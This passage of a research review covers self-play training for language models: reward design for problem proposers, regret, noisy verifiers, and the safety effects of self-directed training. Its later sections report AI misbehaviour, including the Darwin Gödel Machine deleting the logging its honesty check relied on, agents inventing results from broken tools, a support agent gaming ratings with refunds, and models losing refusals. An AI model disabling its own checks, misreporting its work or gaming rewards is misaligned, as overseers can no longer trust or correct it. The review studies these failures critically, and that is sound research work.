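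These checks also can't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training with different random seeds. The run with the Guide was ahead at every point, which is encouraging, but those points are not independent confirmations. The curve counts every theorem solved so far, so an early lead tends to last.

There is therefore much stronger evidence that the Guide changed what the proposer wrote than that it raised the final score. The gap in scores could widen in a longer run, since the tangled theorems appeared late, but a fitted ceiling can't establish that. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the run several times with each version, though that would be expensive.

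### People behind the Guide

Self-Guided Self-Play was less independent than its name suggests. Bailey and colleagues first did a long test run, read the theorems it produced, and changed the Guide's instructions to mark down theorems with the flaws they found. They repeated this several times and report that the wording of the instructions greatly affected what the proposer wrote. The rule against long strings of "or" clauses presumably came from this reading.

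The Guide also needed training first, because the original prover gave its ratings in a usable format only 54.7% of the time. Bailey and colleagues raised this to over 99% by training it on 2,048 examples written with GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

Lenat read EURISKO's rules each morning and removed the bad ones. Bailey and colleagues instead read theorems from test runs before the main run and wrote fixed instructions for the Guide, which could then rate far more theorems than anyone could read. But the instructions cover only flaws that appeared in the test runs. A proposer in a longer run might find a kind of useless theorem that is short, clear and apparently relevant, and the Guide would rate it highly.

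Freezing the Guide prevents the proposer and solver from shifting its standards during training. But Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, where the theorems that help will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide on data showing which theorems were followed by a solved target. This would tie its ratings to results, but it would also make the Guide part of the training loop, so someone would need to check that its standards were still improving.

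### Valid problems that are no longer useful

Pu and colleagues concluded that a strict gate is enough to keep self-play stable, whatever the reward. Bailey and colleagues found that the quality of the problems declined even though Lean checked every proof. These results do not contradict each other, because they concern different failures.

In Pu and colleagues' ungated runs, the solver lost a skill it had started with. The solver trained without the Guide had no such loss. It kept proving theorems and finished well ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning, but each new problem was less useful. A validity check can prevent the loss of skill because it keeps out problems with no reliable answer. It doesn't stop new problems from becoming less useful, since a convoluted theorem with a correct proof is still valid.

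The two experiments also measured success differently. Pu and colleagues mainly tested the solver on the kind of task it practiced, so nearly any sound problem was relevant. Bailey and colleagues had a fixed list of theorems to prove, so a sound problem could still be irrelevant. Pu and colleagues describe the gate and the Guide as independent measures that designers could combine. Their broader claim that gating matters more than reward design holds for stability, but these longer runs are no evidence that it also holds for usefulness.

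*CompassPlay* provides a second example of valid but useless problems, using the same 3,323 targets and the same prover. Its proposer starts from a theorem the solver has already proved and writes a new one. It earns reward when training on the new theorem would push the solver in the same direction as training on the original proof. The easiest way to earn this reward is to write the original theorem again. At one checkpoint, 77.5% of the eligible theorems were exact copies apart from the names of the theorem and its variables. Lean does not reject these copies, because a renamed theorem is as provable as the original.

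Copying was less rewarding for Bailey and colleagues' proposer, because it started from unsolved theorems, and a copy of a theorem that the solver can't prove earns nothing. Their Guide alone would have done little to prevent copying. Its instructions give a copy 0 for relevance, but a simple copy with no unnecessary assumptions would still score 3 out of 8.

Multiplying *CompassPlay*'s reward by a measure of how much the new theorem differs from the original cut exact copies to about 1%. After 150 rounds, this version had solved 2,031 targets, against 2,010 for a version rewarded for difficulty alone. With one run of each, a difference of 21 theorems is too small to establish which reward is better. The version that copied heavily had also been ahead of the difficulty-only version, by about three theorems on average. A count of solved targets would not have revealed the copying, which became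 obvious only when someone compared the new theorems with their originals.

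## Theory of rewards for choosing problems

*CompassPlay*'s proposer copied old theorems because copying was the easiest way to earn its reward. Designers can look for such shortcuts before training by working out which problem would earn the most reward. Researchers did this for several simple rewards long before language models wrote their own problems.

### Failure, surprise and progress

The simplest scheme rewards the proposer whenever the solver fails, so the proposer does best by choosing problems that nobody can solve. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) gave this reward to a program that built mazes, and the program learned to put the goal out of reach. In another test, the proposer could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once it could push at full strength, the robot's score fell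 to zero and stayed there.

A reward for surprise is highest where the learner predicts worst, so it favors noise. The standard example is a television showing static, where the next picture is always unpredictable. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a test in which agents in a maze could change the channel on a television. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. A perfectly regular process can cause the same problem if the learner is too weak to predict it.

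*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures the effect on a grid of 900 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black-or-white pixels. The picture never changes in half the cells and is random on every visit in the other half. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for surprise had an average error of 7.11 on the unchanging pictures. Guessing one-half for every pixel gives an error of about 7.07 (√200 × 0.5), so the agent had learned almost nothing about those pictures.

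An agent rewarded for learning progress, meaning improvement in its predictions, got the error down to 2.94. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced this reward in 1991, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes it as the first proposed solution to the television problem. In Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the agent looks for observations that it can't yet compress but could learn to. It loses interest in what it already predicts and in what seems likely to remain unpredictable.

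Suppose someone measures a solver's success rate on four problems before and after practice:

| Problem | Before | After | Failure reward | Learnability reward | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sum | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False theorem | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| New kind of equation | 60% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Only the progress reward ranks the equation first. The learnability reward excludes the false theorem but still prefers the coin toss to the equation.

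Progress is hard to measure. With eight attempts before practice and eight after, at a success rate near one-half, chance alone produces differences of about 25 percentage points. Measuring a one-point improvement from a single training step to within half a point takes about 20,000 attempts before the step and as many after. Each step also usually trains on many problems, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

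Measures that take less compute can bring the television problem back. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that an agent's prediction error rises while it watches the television and falls when it looks away. An agent rewarded for any fall in error from one moment to the next would therefore be rewarded for looking away, even though it had learned nothing.

Even a perfect measure of progress would not show whether a skill is worth learning. A solver could make steady progress on the grammar of an invented language that nobody uses.

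### Making the proposer do the task first

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, ruled out impossible problems by having the proposer carry out each task itself. Their proposer, Alice, moves through an environment and stops. The solver, Bob, then has to undo what Alice did or, if the environment resets, repeat it. Apart from a scaling constant, the rewards are

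Alice's reward = max(0, Bob's time − Alice's time)

Bob's reward = −Bob's time

If Bob fails, his time counts as the episode's limit minus Alice's time. Suppose the limit is 30 steps. If Alice took 5 steps, Bob's time counts as 25 and she earns 20. If Alice took 12, Bob's time counts as 18 and she earns only 6. Alice therefore earns the most from the shortest task that Bob can't yet do.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that Alice must earn nothing at equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, because otherwise Bob could gain by taking a quicker route. Bob must also be able to take the quickest route between any two states, because otherwise Alice could take that route and earn the difference. The argument requires a finite environment without randomness, starting points that cover all of it, and a Bob that can store a separate choice for every pair of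 states. It doesn't show that training ever reaches this equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues adapted this scheme for their Self-Questioning Language Models. Their proposer can write a question without answering it first, so tasks are no longer guaranteed to be possible.

### Regret, and where it gets stuck

Regret is the best achievable score on a problem minus the solver's score. Since the best achievable score is usually unknown, Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second player and uses its score instead. The level generator and the second player both earn the difference between the two players' scores, and the main player loses the same amount. With invented scores, four mazes compare as follows:

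| Maze | Second player | Main player | Failure reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One corner to turn | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Long winding corridor | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The failure reward is the same for three of these mazes. Regret is highest for the maze with one corner, the easiest one that the main player still fails. The second player scores higher on that maze because quicker solutions earn more.

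Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, and the generator and second player jointly respond as well as they can, the main player's strategy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They do not prove that training reaches an equilibrium. In tests on human-designed mazes, players trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Players trained with the failure reward solved them in 10% and 0% of trials.

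In practice, PAIRED estimates regret as the second player's best score minus the main player's average score. This partly restores the reward for noise. If success on a level depends on a coin toss, at least one of the second player's several attempts will almost certainly succeed, while the main player will succeed half the time on average. The estimated regret is then about 0.5, although neither player could do any better.

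Exact regret also has a weakness, because it can favour problems on which the player cannot improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the player but have the goal in opposite arms. The player scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it. It can only guess, so it averages 0. Someone who knew which maze it was would always score 1, so the regret is 1 and can never fall. The ordinary mazes in the example give a score of at most 0.9, so their regret never exceeds 0.9. The generator therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, and the player hardly ever sees the mazes it could still learn from.

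Beukman and colleagues propose holding the player's behavior constant on the levels where regret is stuck, then playing the same game on the remaining levels. They prove that repeating this never increases the largest regret on the remaining levels. The proof assumes that each game reaches equilibrium, and they say it is infeasible to run the procedure until it has covered every level.

Regret is still used. *SPADE* (2026) applies it to environments that a language model writes as programs. But according to *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), a common alternative is now *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solve rate. This is another learnability reward, and it gives the guessed coin toss the highest possible score.

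### Theorems as a network

Chen and Li ask whether a proposer with no reward could keep a theorem prover improving. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if any prover of the kind they consider would find them about equally hard. In each round, the proposer moves from a theorem with a known proof to a randomly chosen neighbor. The solver then looks for a proof of the new theorem, and the next round's training uses any proof it finds.

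The analysis rests on five assumptions:

1. The system starts with some theorems whose proofs it knows.
2. Training on enough theorems with known proofs produces a solver that succeeds at least a share *p* of the time on all but a small share ε of theorems from the same source.
3. The solver's success rates on linked theorems differ by at most *p*/2. If it can prove a theorem, it therefore has a fair chance with each neighbor, and repeated attempts will find a proof.
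4. The proposer can list every neighbor of any theorem.
5. The network is infinite, each theorem has finitely many neighbors, and no finite group of theorems is nearly cut off. If every neighbor is equally likely to be chosen, this means that when you count the links of each theorem in a group and add them up, at least a share 1/κ of the total leads outside.

Chen and Li prove that, with high probability, the number of theorems the solver can prove after *t* rounds is then at least

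a constant × ((1 − ε) ÷ (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ

The guaranteed number grows exponentially if ε is below 1/(2κ²). For example, if every theorem has three neighbors and the network has no loops, κ is 3 and the limit on ε is about 5.6%. With an ε of 1%, the guaranteed number grows by about 10% per round. At 10%, it shrinks each round, so the formula guarantees nothing. If as few as a tenth of a group's links lead outside it, κ is 10 and ε has to be below 0.5%.

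The fifth assumption, about connections, is probably the least realistic. In a long chain of theorems, only two links lead out of a connected stretch, however long it is, so no value of κ works. Chen and Li illustrate the third and fourth assumptions with a family of problems about discrete logarithms, but this family forms a ring and fails the fifth for the same reason. Real mathematics may consist of dense fields with few links between them, which would also fail it.

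Real systems also train their proposers, whereas the theorem's proposer follows fixed probabilities. It has no reward to exploit, so the theorem can't rule out self-gaming, including the tangled theorems in Bailey and colleagues' long runs. Their frozen proposer is closer to the theorem's, but it produced fewer useful problems over time. One likely reason is that a language model can't produce every neighbor of a theorem, which the fourth assumption requires.

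Exponential growth could also consist of ever more arithmetic facts. Chen and Li therefore count how many theorems lie within τ steps of something the solver can prove, where τ is a small number. Two solvers may each prove six theorems, but the one whose six are spread over two fields has more within reach. To score a set of training theorems, they start a random walk from the set and look at where it is after τ steps:

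diversity = 1 ÷ (sum over all theorems of (chance of ending there)² ÷ (long-run chance of being there))

With two fields of equal size, the score is 1 if the walk ends evenly across both and 0.5 if it ends evenly across only one. Chen and Li prove that, for a successfully trained solver, a high score guarantees that many theorems are within reach. They also design a proposer that raises the score by crossing between fields more often, and prove that it improves the guaranteed speed of exploration on one family of networks, made of identical and tightly linked clusters. They only conjecture that it would help on other clustered networks and that more diversity would reduce needlessly complicated theorems.

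### The argument from learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, make a broader claim with less proof behind it. They argue that self-play keeps improving a model only if the data it produces contain more learnable information from one round to the next. Their premises are roughly these:

1. What is learnable depends on the learner. Among all models within a limit on size and computing time, take the one that minimizes its own length plus the length of the data when encoded with its help. The model's length measures the structure that this learner can extract, a quantity called epiplexity. The rest of the data looks random to it.
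2. The proposer, solver and verifier all draw on the same model's weights. Rearranging what is in the weights adds no information in the classical sense, but it can make some of it easier to learn. For instance, it is easy to multiply two large primes and hard to recover them from the product, so a model can cheaply write problems that are hard for it to solve.
3. A model of fixed size can absorb only so much structure, and a closed system has only so much to offer.

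They conclude that improvement lasts only if the solver's gains carry over to the proposer and verifier, the model's capacity grows, and the system seeks out new material from outside.

One part of this rests on a theorem by other researchers. They proved that when a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, a learner with limited computing time faces more uncertainty in one direction than in the other. The theorem assumes that such functions exist, and the three requirements are argued from it rather than proved. I also think it is too strong to require more learnable information each round. A student who reads a chapter every week keeps improving even if each chapter has only as much to teach as the last.

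Liu and colleagues estimated epiplexity for the Absolute Zero Reasoner's three kinds of problem. Induction problems, which require the solver to write a program, had much higher estimated epiplexity than the other two kinds. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the estimate fluctuated without rising steadily. This fits their explanation of why self-play stalls, but they had no run with a steady rise for comparison.

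Many real systems are not closed in the way the argument requires. Python and Lean can supply facts that the weights lack. In one case, answers from executed code corrected a model's mistakes about rounding. The argument fits R-Zero better, since its answers come from the model's own votes. Capacity also may not need to grow, at least in the medium term, because Bailey and colleagues' model kept proving new theorems for more than 200 rounds without getting larger. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that learnable information need not be useful, so a degenerate curriculum could contain plenty of learnable information.

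### How much noise learning can survive

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied verifiers that sometimes mark answers wrongly. They summarize a verifier by Youden's index:

*J* = share of right answers it accepts − share of wrong answers it accepts

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, and one that ignores the answer has a *J* of 0. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.7.

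Let *p* be the share of the solver's answers to one problem that are wrong. When training compares each answer with others to the same problem, *p* changes in the simplest case at the rate

−η × (*J* ÷ σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Everything except *J* is positive, so wrong answers die out if *J* is above 0 and take over if it is below. At exactly 0, there is no push either way. Rad and colleagues prove that this still holds when there are several right and wrong answers, provided that training takes small steps and always uses fresh attempts. In their model, noise above the threshold slows learning without changing where it ends.

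They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping marks at random. The model started at about 12.8%. Each result is the average of five runs.

| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
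| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results support the threshold at zero. The runs covered the problems only twice, so they can't show whether noisy training would eventually catch up with clean training.

The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 differ because speed also depends on σ. Most answers were wrong at the start, so a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives much more varied marks than one that rejects 70% of right answers. At the starting accuracy, σ is about 0.44 for the verifier that accepts wrong answers and 0.19 for the one that rejects right answers, so the formula predicts slower early learning with the former.

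### Why self-play failed above the threshold

Pu and colleagues applied the same index to their leaking gate. The gate admits every valid program and a share ε of the invalid ones, so *J* = 1 − ε. Accuracy on the practiced skill collapsed at a 40% leak, even though *J* was still 0.6, well above zero. Even a gate that admitted everything would have a *J* of 0, so *J* would never fall below the threshold.

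Pu and colleagues blame the feedback loop between bad problems and the proposer. Rad and colleagues assume a fixed set of problems, so this loop is absent from their analysis. Pu and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their experiment did not separate the loop's effect from others.

The two values of *J* also measure different things. Rad and colleagues' index describes how a verifier marks answers, while Pu and colleagues' describes how a gate sorts problems. The leak experiment rewarded the solver for agreement among its attempts, so when most of them gave the same wrong answer, training favored that answer however strict the gate was. A program with unpredictable output may have no right answer, and then *J* for the marking has no meaning. The collapse therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover the gate's *J*.

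The assumption that errors are random also fails for real verifiers. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, so that *J* is 0.95. If it accepts that 5% at random, right answers earn far more on average than wrong ones and replace them. But if the verifier always accepts one particular trick, and that trick makes up 5% of the wrong answers, the trick earns as much as a right answer. As the other wrong answers become rarer, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts rises towards 100% and *J* falls towards 0. Rad and colleagues' equation allows *J* to change over time, but they leave studying solvers and verifiers that change together to future work.

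Repeating the leak experiment with rewards based on true outputs would help separate these explanations. One run could freeze the proposer and another could let it learn, with the verifier's marking accuracy recorded separately. If only the run with a learning proposer collapsed while the marking stayed accurate, that would be good evidence for Pu and colleagues' feedback loop.

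## Tests of safety behaviour after self-directed training

The experiments so far measured whether a system kept improving at the problems it practised. Training can also change behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. For example, a model that spends hundreds of steps writing and solving Python puzzles might become more willing to write malware, even if none of the puzzles involved it.

### The "uh-oh moment"

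Zhao and colleagues raised a safety concern about their own system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, after reading some of its output. At step 132 of a run that started from Llama-3.1-8B, the model planned a new problem built on an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function that other machine-learning models would find hard to work out. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment". They say that the Llama model produced such reasoning "occasionally" and that they saw "several instances", but they print only one and give no count.

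Much of the passage comes from the proposer's instructions, which call for a program whose output is hard to predict, mention a "test subject" who will try to work it out, and describe the exercise as an I.Q. test. The model repeated this assignment in a grandiose tone and added little of substance except the remark about less intelligent humans.

One sample can't show that training caused even the tone. Testing that would require giving the same prompt to the Llama model many times before and after training and comparing how often similar text appears. An increase could still be a side effect of training rather than a sign of a changed goal, because each update makes everything in a well-rewarded response more likely, including any boasting that came before a good problem. A changed goal should also affect what the model does, for instance by making its problems misleading in ways that earn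 no extra reward. Zhao and colleagues print the reasoning without the function that followed it, so readers can't check whether the problem was misleading.

### Safety scores before and after self-play

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested behaviour directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes in unintended and possibly harmful directions. They took four models released by Zhao and colleagues, all trained from versions of Qwen2.5, and compared each with its starting model.

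The tests used harmful requests from three sets: 400 from HarmBench, 300 from HEx-PHI and about 21,300 from SALAD-Bench. Another model judged whether each answer was safe. The two coding models also received 160 RedCode-Gen requests for malicious code, and their score was the percentage they refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench, % safe | HEx-PHI, % safe | SALAD-Bench, % safe | RedCode-Gen, % refused |
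|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | |
| 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | |
| 7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| 14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All fourteen scores fell. The smallest drop on HarmBench, 18 requests out of 400, could be chance on its own, but SALAD-Bench is large enough that drops of 6 to 9 points are unlikely to be chance. But each model came from a single training run, so the size of the decline might differ in another.

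Refusals of requests for malicious code changed the most. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-play and only 1 afterwards. Each request was for a Python function, which is close to what the model had been practising. A habit of answering every coding task would explain the result better than a new tendency to favour malware. The score counts any attempt as a failure to refuse, even if the code is broken or irrelevant, so it doesn't measure how much working malware the trained model could produce.

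None of the four models started as a finished chat assistant, and they already gave unsafe answers to about a third of HarmBench's requests before self-play. Some of the answers scored as safe may have been merely rambling or confused. If self-play made the models better at following instructions, their safety scores could have fallen even if they refused harmful requests as often as before.

Shao and colleagues also repeated the training on both 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The scores fell gradually, which suggests a side effect that builds up with training.

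SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer through tasks that a separate curriculum generator makes progressively harder, showed a similar decline in safety. On a set of 140 risky situations, the share in which it completed the unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Greater skill probably explains part of the increase, since its success rate on ordinary tasks in a word processor also rose, from 4.4% to 31.8%. But skill doesn't explain all of the increase, because before training the agent avoided clicking on phishing websites and refused to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten viewers. After training, it clicked on the websites and started editing the video.

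### Models that had already learned to refuse

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three small assistants that already had safety training, which makes the decline easier to interpret. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model for 500 steps with Absolute Zero or EVOL-RL, another self-training method, and tested them on a separate set of 520 harmful requests.

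The models refused 96% to 99% of the requests at first. Their refusal rate fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps, then more slowly to around 70% to 75%. Confused answers from an unfinished model can't explain this drop, because these models started by refusing almost everything. The 500 steps were too few to tell whether the decline had stopped for good.

Liu and colleagues propose protecting the part of the model that produces refusals. They break the model's internal activity into many features and identify the small group, under 2% of the total, that most increases the chance of a refusal. During self-play, they penalise changes in how strongly those features respond. They report that this preserved refusals better than adding a safety score to the reward, with little loss of ability.

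They also prove a limit on the damage. If the penalty term stays at or below ε, the average probability of refusing changes by at most

*C* × √ε

where *C* is a constant that depends on the model. Halving the guaranteed maximum change therefore requires a penalty term four times smaller. How reassuring this is depends on the size of *C*, and the guarantee covers only refusals of the kind of request used to measure them.

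### Would ordinary fine-tuning do the same?

Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data probably causes much of the same decline. Shao and colleagues found no harmful content in the self-play data. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the 7B coding model's correct solutions to its self-play problems, without any proposer or reward. The copy's safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with a fall to 63.5% after self-play.

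Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that pressure to perform well on a task is a main cause of the decline, and they cite earlier studies in which harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a related effect in models that learned to reason from harmless examples. The models became more compliant and sometimes reasoned that a harmful request was acceptable. A little training in reasoning about safety greatly reduced the problem.

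The imitation experiment doesn't isolate the effect of self-direction, because both trained models learned from the same self-written problems. A better comparison would start from one safety-trained assistant and apply the same reinforcement learning to self-written problems in some runs and human-written problems in others. If refusals fell equally in both sets of runs, letting the model choose its problems would not be the cause.

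The loss of refusals fits the definition of objective drift if the designers wanted the models to keep refusing harmful requests. It was not self-gaming, since complying with such requests brought no reward during training. The most likely mechanism is forgetting, because nothing in the reward preserves the old behaviour.

Shao and colleagues argue that self-directed training is also harder to correct, because people have less control over the data. That seems overstated for systems like the Absolute Zero Reasoner. Its training code assembles every batch, so designers could add examples of refusals, much as R-Few adds human-written questions.

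Repairing the model afterwards also worked fairly well. Shao and colleagues trained the plain 7B model on 1,000 pairs of answers, with the safe answer in each pair marked as preferred. This raised its safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64% originally. They call the repair incomplete, but the remaining gap is only 5 requests out of 400.

### Changes without retraining

Some agents improve by saving notes on earlier work, without changing the language model's weights. Shao and colleagues tested one built on a Qwen3 coding model with 480 billion parameters, far larger than any of the self-play models. The agent saved strategies from three rounds of software repairs. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. The new prompt also included an instruction to learn from earlier successes, which may account for part of the drop. Telling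 the agent to treat the notes only as a reference raised refusals to 66.9%.

In another test, a simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and remembered how customers had rated each response. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly deteriorated. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. This is a small case of exploiting a fixed score, because the ratings were meant to reflect good service and refunds were an easier way to get high ones.

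The closest measurement of deception came from 30 tasks that required a tool the researchers had deliberately broken, so an honest agent would have reported the failure. The Qwen3 agent invented a result in 22 tasks when it could use about 1,300 stored plans from earlier tasks, and in 19 when it could not. For GPT-4.1, the number was 21 with stored plans and 18 without. Three extra cases for each model is weak evidence, and neither model had gone through self-play.

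### Self-play that trains models to resist attacks

Self-play can also make models safer when it rewards safety. In the basic version, the proposer is an attacker that writes harmful requests, often disguised, and the solver is a defender that learns to resist them. A judge decides whether each response is harmful, and the attacker earns reward when it is.

Impossible problems are less of a danger here than in mathematics, because the defender can always decline a harmful request. The defender's obvious shortcut is to refuse everything, which would defeat every attack, so a useful test also has to measure whether the model still helps with harmless requests.

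*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports measured gains from a related method, in which automated attacks adapt to the weaknesses of the model being trained. The researchers took four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and first removed their safety training by fine-tuning them on answers to harmful questions. They then alternated between finding new weaknesses and training the models on about 1,000 comparisons between answers, to improve both safety and helpfulness.

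Safety improved by 41.2% on collections of attacks and by 35% on SALAD-Bench, while the models stayed helpful. These gains look large partly because the models started without their safety training. A fairer comparison is with models that learned from a fixed set of human judgements, and the adaptive method beat those by 17.1% and 12.3%.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tested self-written safety material without an attacker. After a later round of fine-tuning, models trained on their own material resisted attacks better than models trained on material by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model. This held at every model size tested. Writing its own training data therefore doesn't in itself make a model less safe. The content of the data and the aim of the reward seem to matter more.

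*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) and the three-role *TriPlay-RL* (2026) also apply self-play to safety. *TriPlay-RL* describes balancing safety and usefulness as still difficult. A natural next experiment would add an attacker and a defender to a system like the Absolute Zero Reasoner, then check whether it still refuses harmful requests as it learns to code.

### A coding agent that disabled a check

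Losing refusals is a side effect, but the Darwin Gödel Machine interfered with the check on its own behaviour. This coding agent rewrites its own code, tests the new versions and builds on those that score well. In one experiment, its developers wanted to stop it from claiming to have used tools, such as a program that runs tests, when it hadn't. Their check relied on special markers in the log of the agent's tool use. One version earned a high score without solving the problem. It removed the code that logged the markers, so the check had nothing to detect.

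The coding agent removed true entries from the record used to score it. This is the nearest modern parallel to EURISKO's H59, which added false entries to its own record.

People noticed both by looking at what the program had done. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its earlier versions and the changes between them, so its developers could trace the high score to the missing markers. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can inspect the code around a language model, such as its prompts, tools and stopping rules. When self-play changes a model's weights, people have no comparable edit to read and must rely on tests of its behaviour.

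The incident shows that a modern system can find this kind of shortcut, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. It also doesn't show that the Absolute Zero Reasoner, whose model can't edit its own scores, could do the same.

### Long runs, large models and company training

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, distinguish an isolated unsafe act from one that affects later versions of a system. Suppose two coding agents each get around a permission check. One does it once and keeps no record, while the other saves the trick as a reusable skill, earns high scores with it, and passes it on to a model that trains on its work. Most of the tests above compare a model before and after training, which can reveal a decline in safety but can't trace how a particular habit spread.

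Gong and colleagues leave open whether safety training survives a long series of varied updates. The self-play tests in this section lasted at most a few hundred steps. The convoluted theorems in Self-Guided Self-Play appeared only late in a much longer run, and a change in safety behaviour could also take that long to appear.

The tests also don't examine whether gaming leads to wider misconduct. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which models that learned to exploit flawed rewards went on to misbehave in other tasks. A proposer that learns to write useless but well-rewarded theorems might also start to misbehave elsewhere, or the habit might stay confined to theorems. Researchers could check this directly by running the same safety tests on Self-Guided Self-Play with and without its Guide.

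The largest self-play model in these tests had 14 billion parameters. Larger models may retain their refusal behaviour better, or they may be better at finding ways around checks. None of the tests covers self-directed training inside the leading AI companies.
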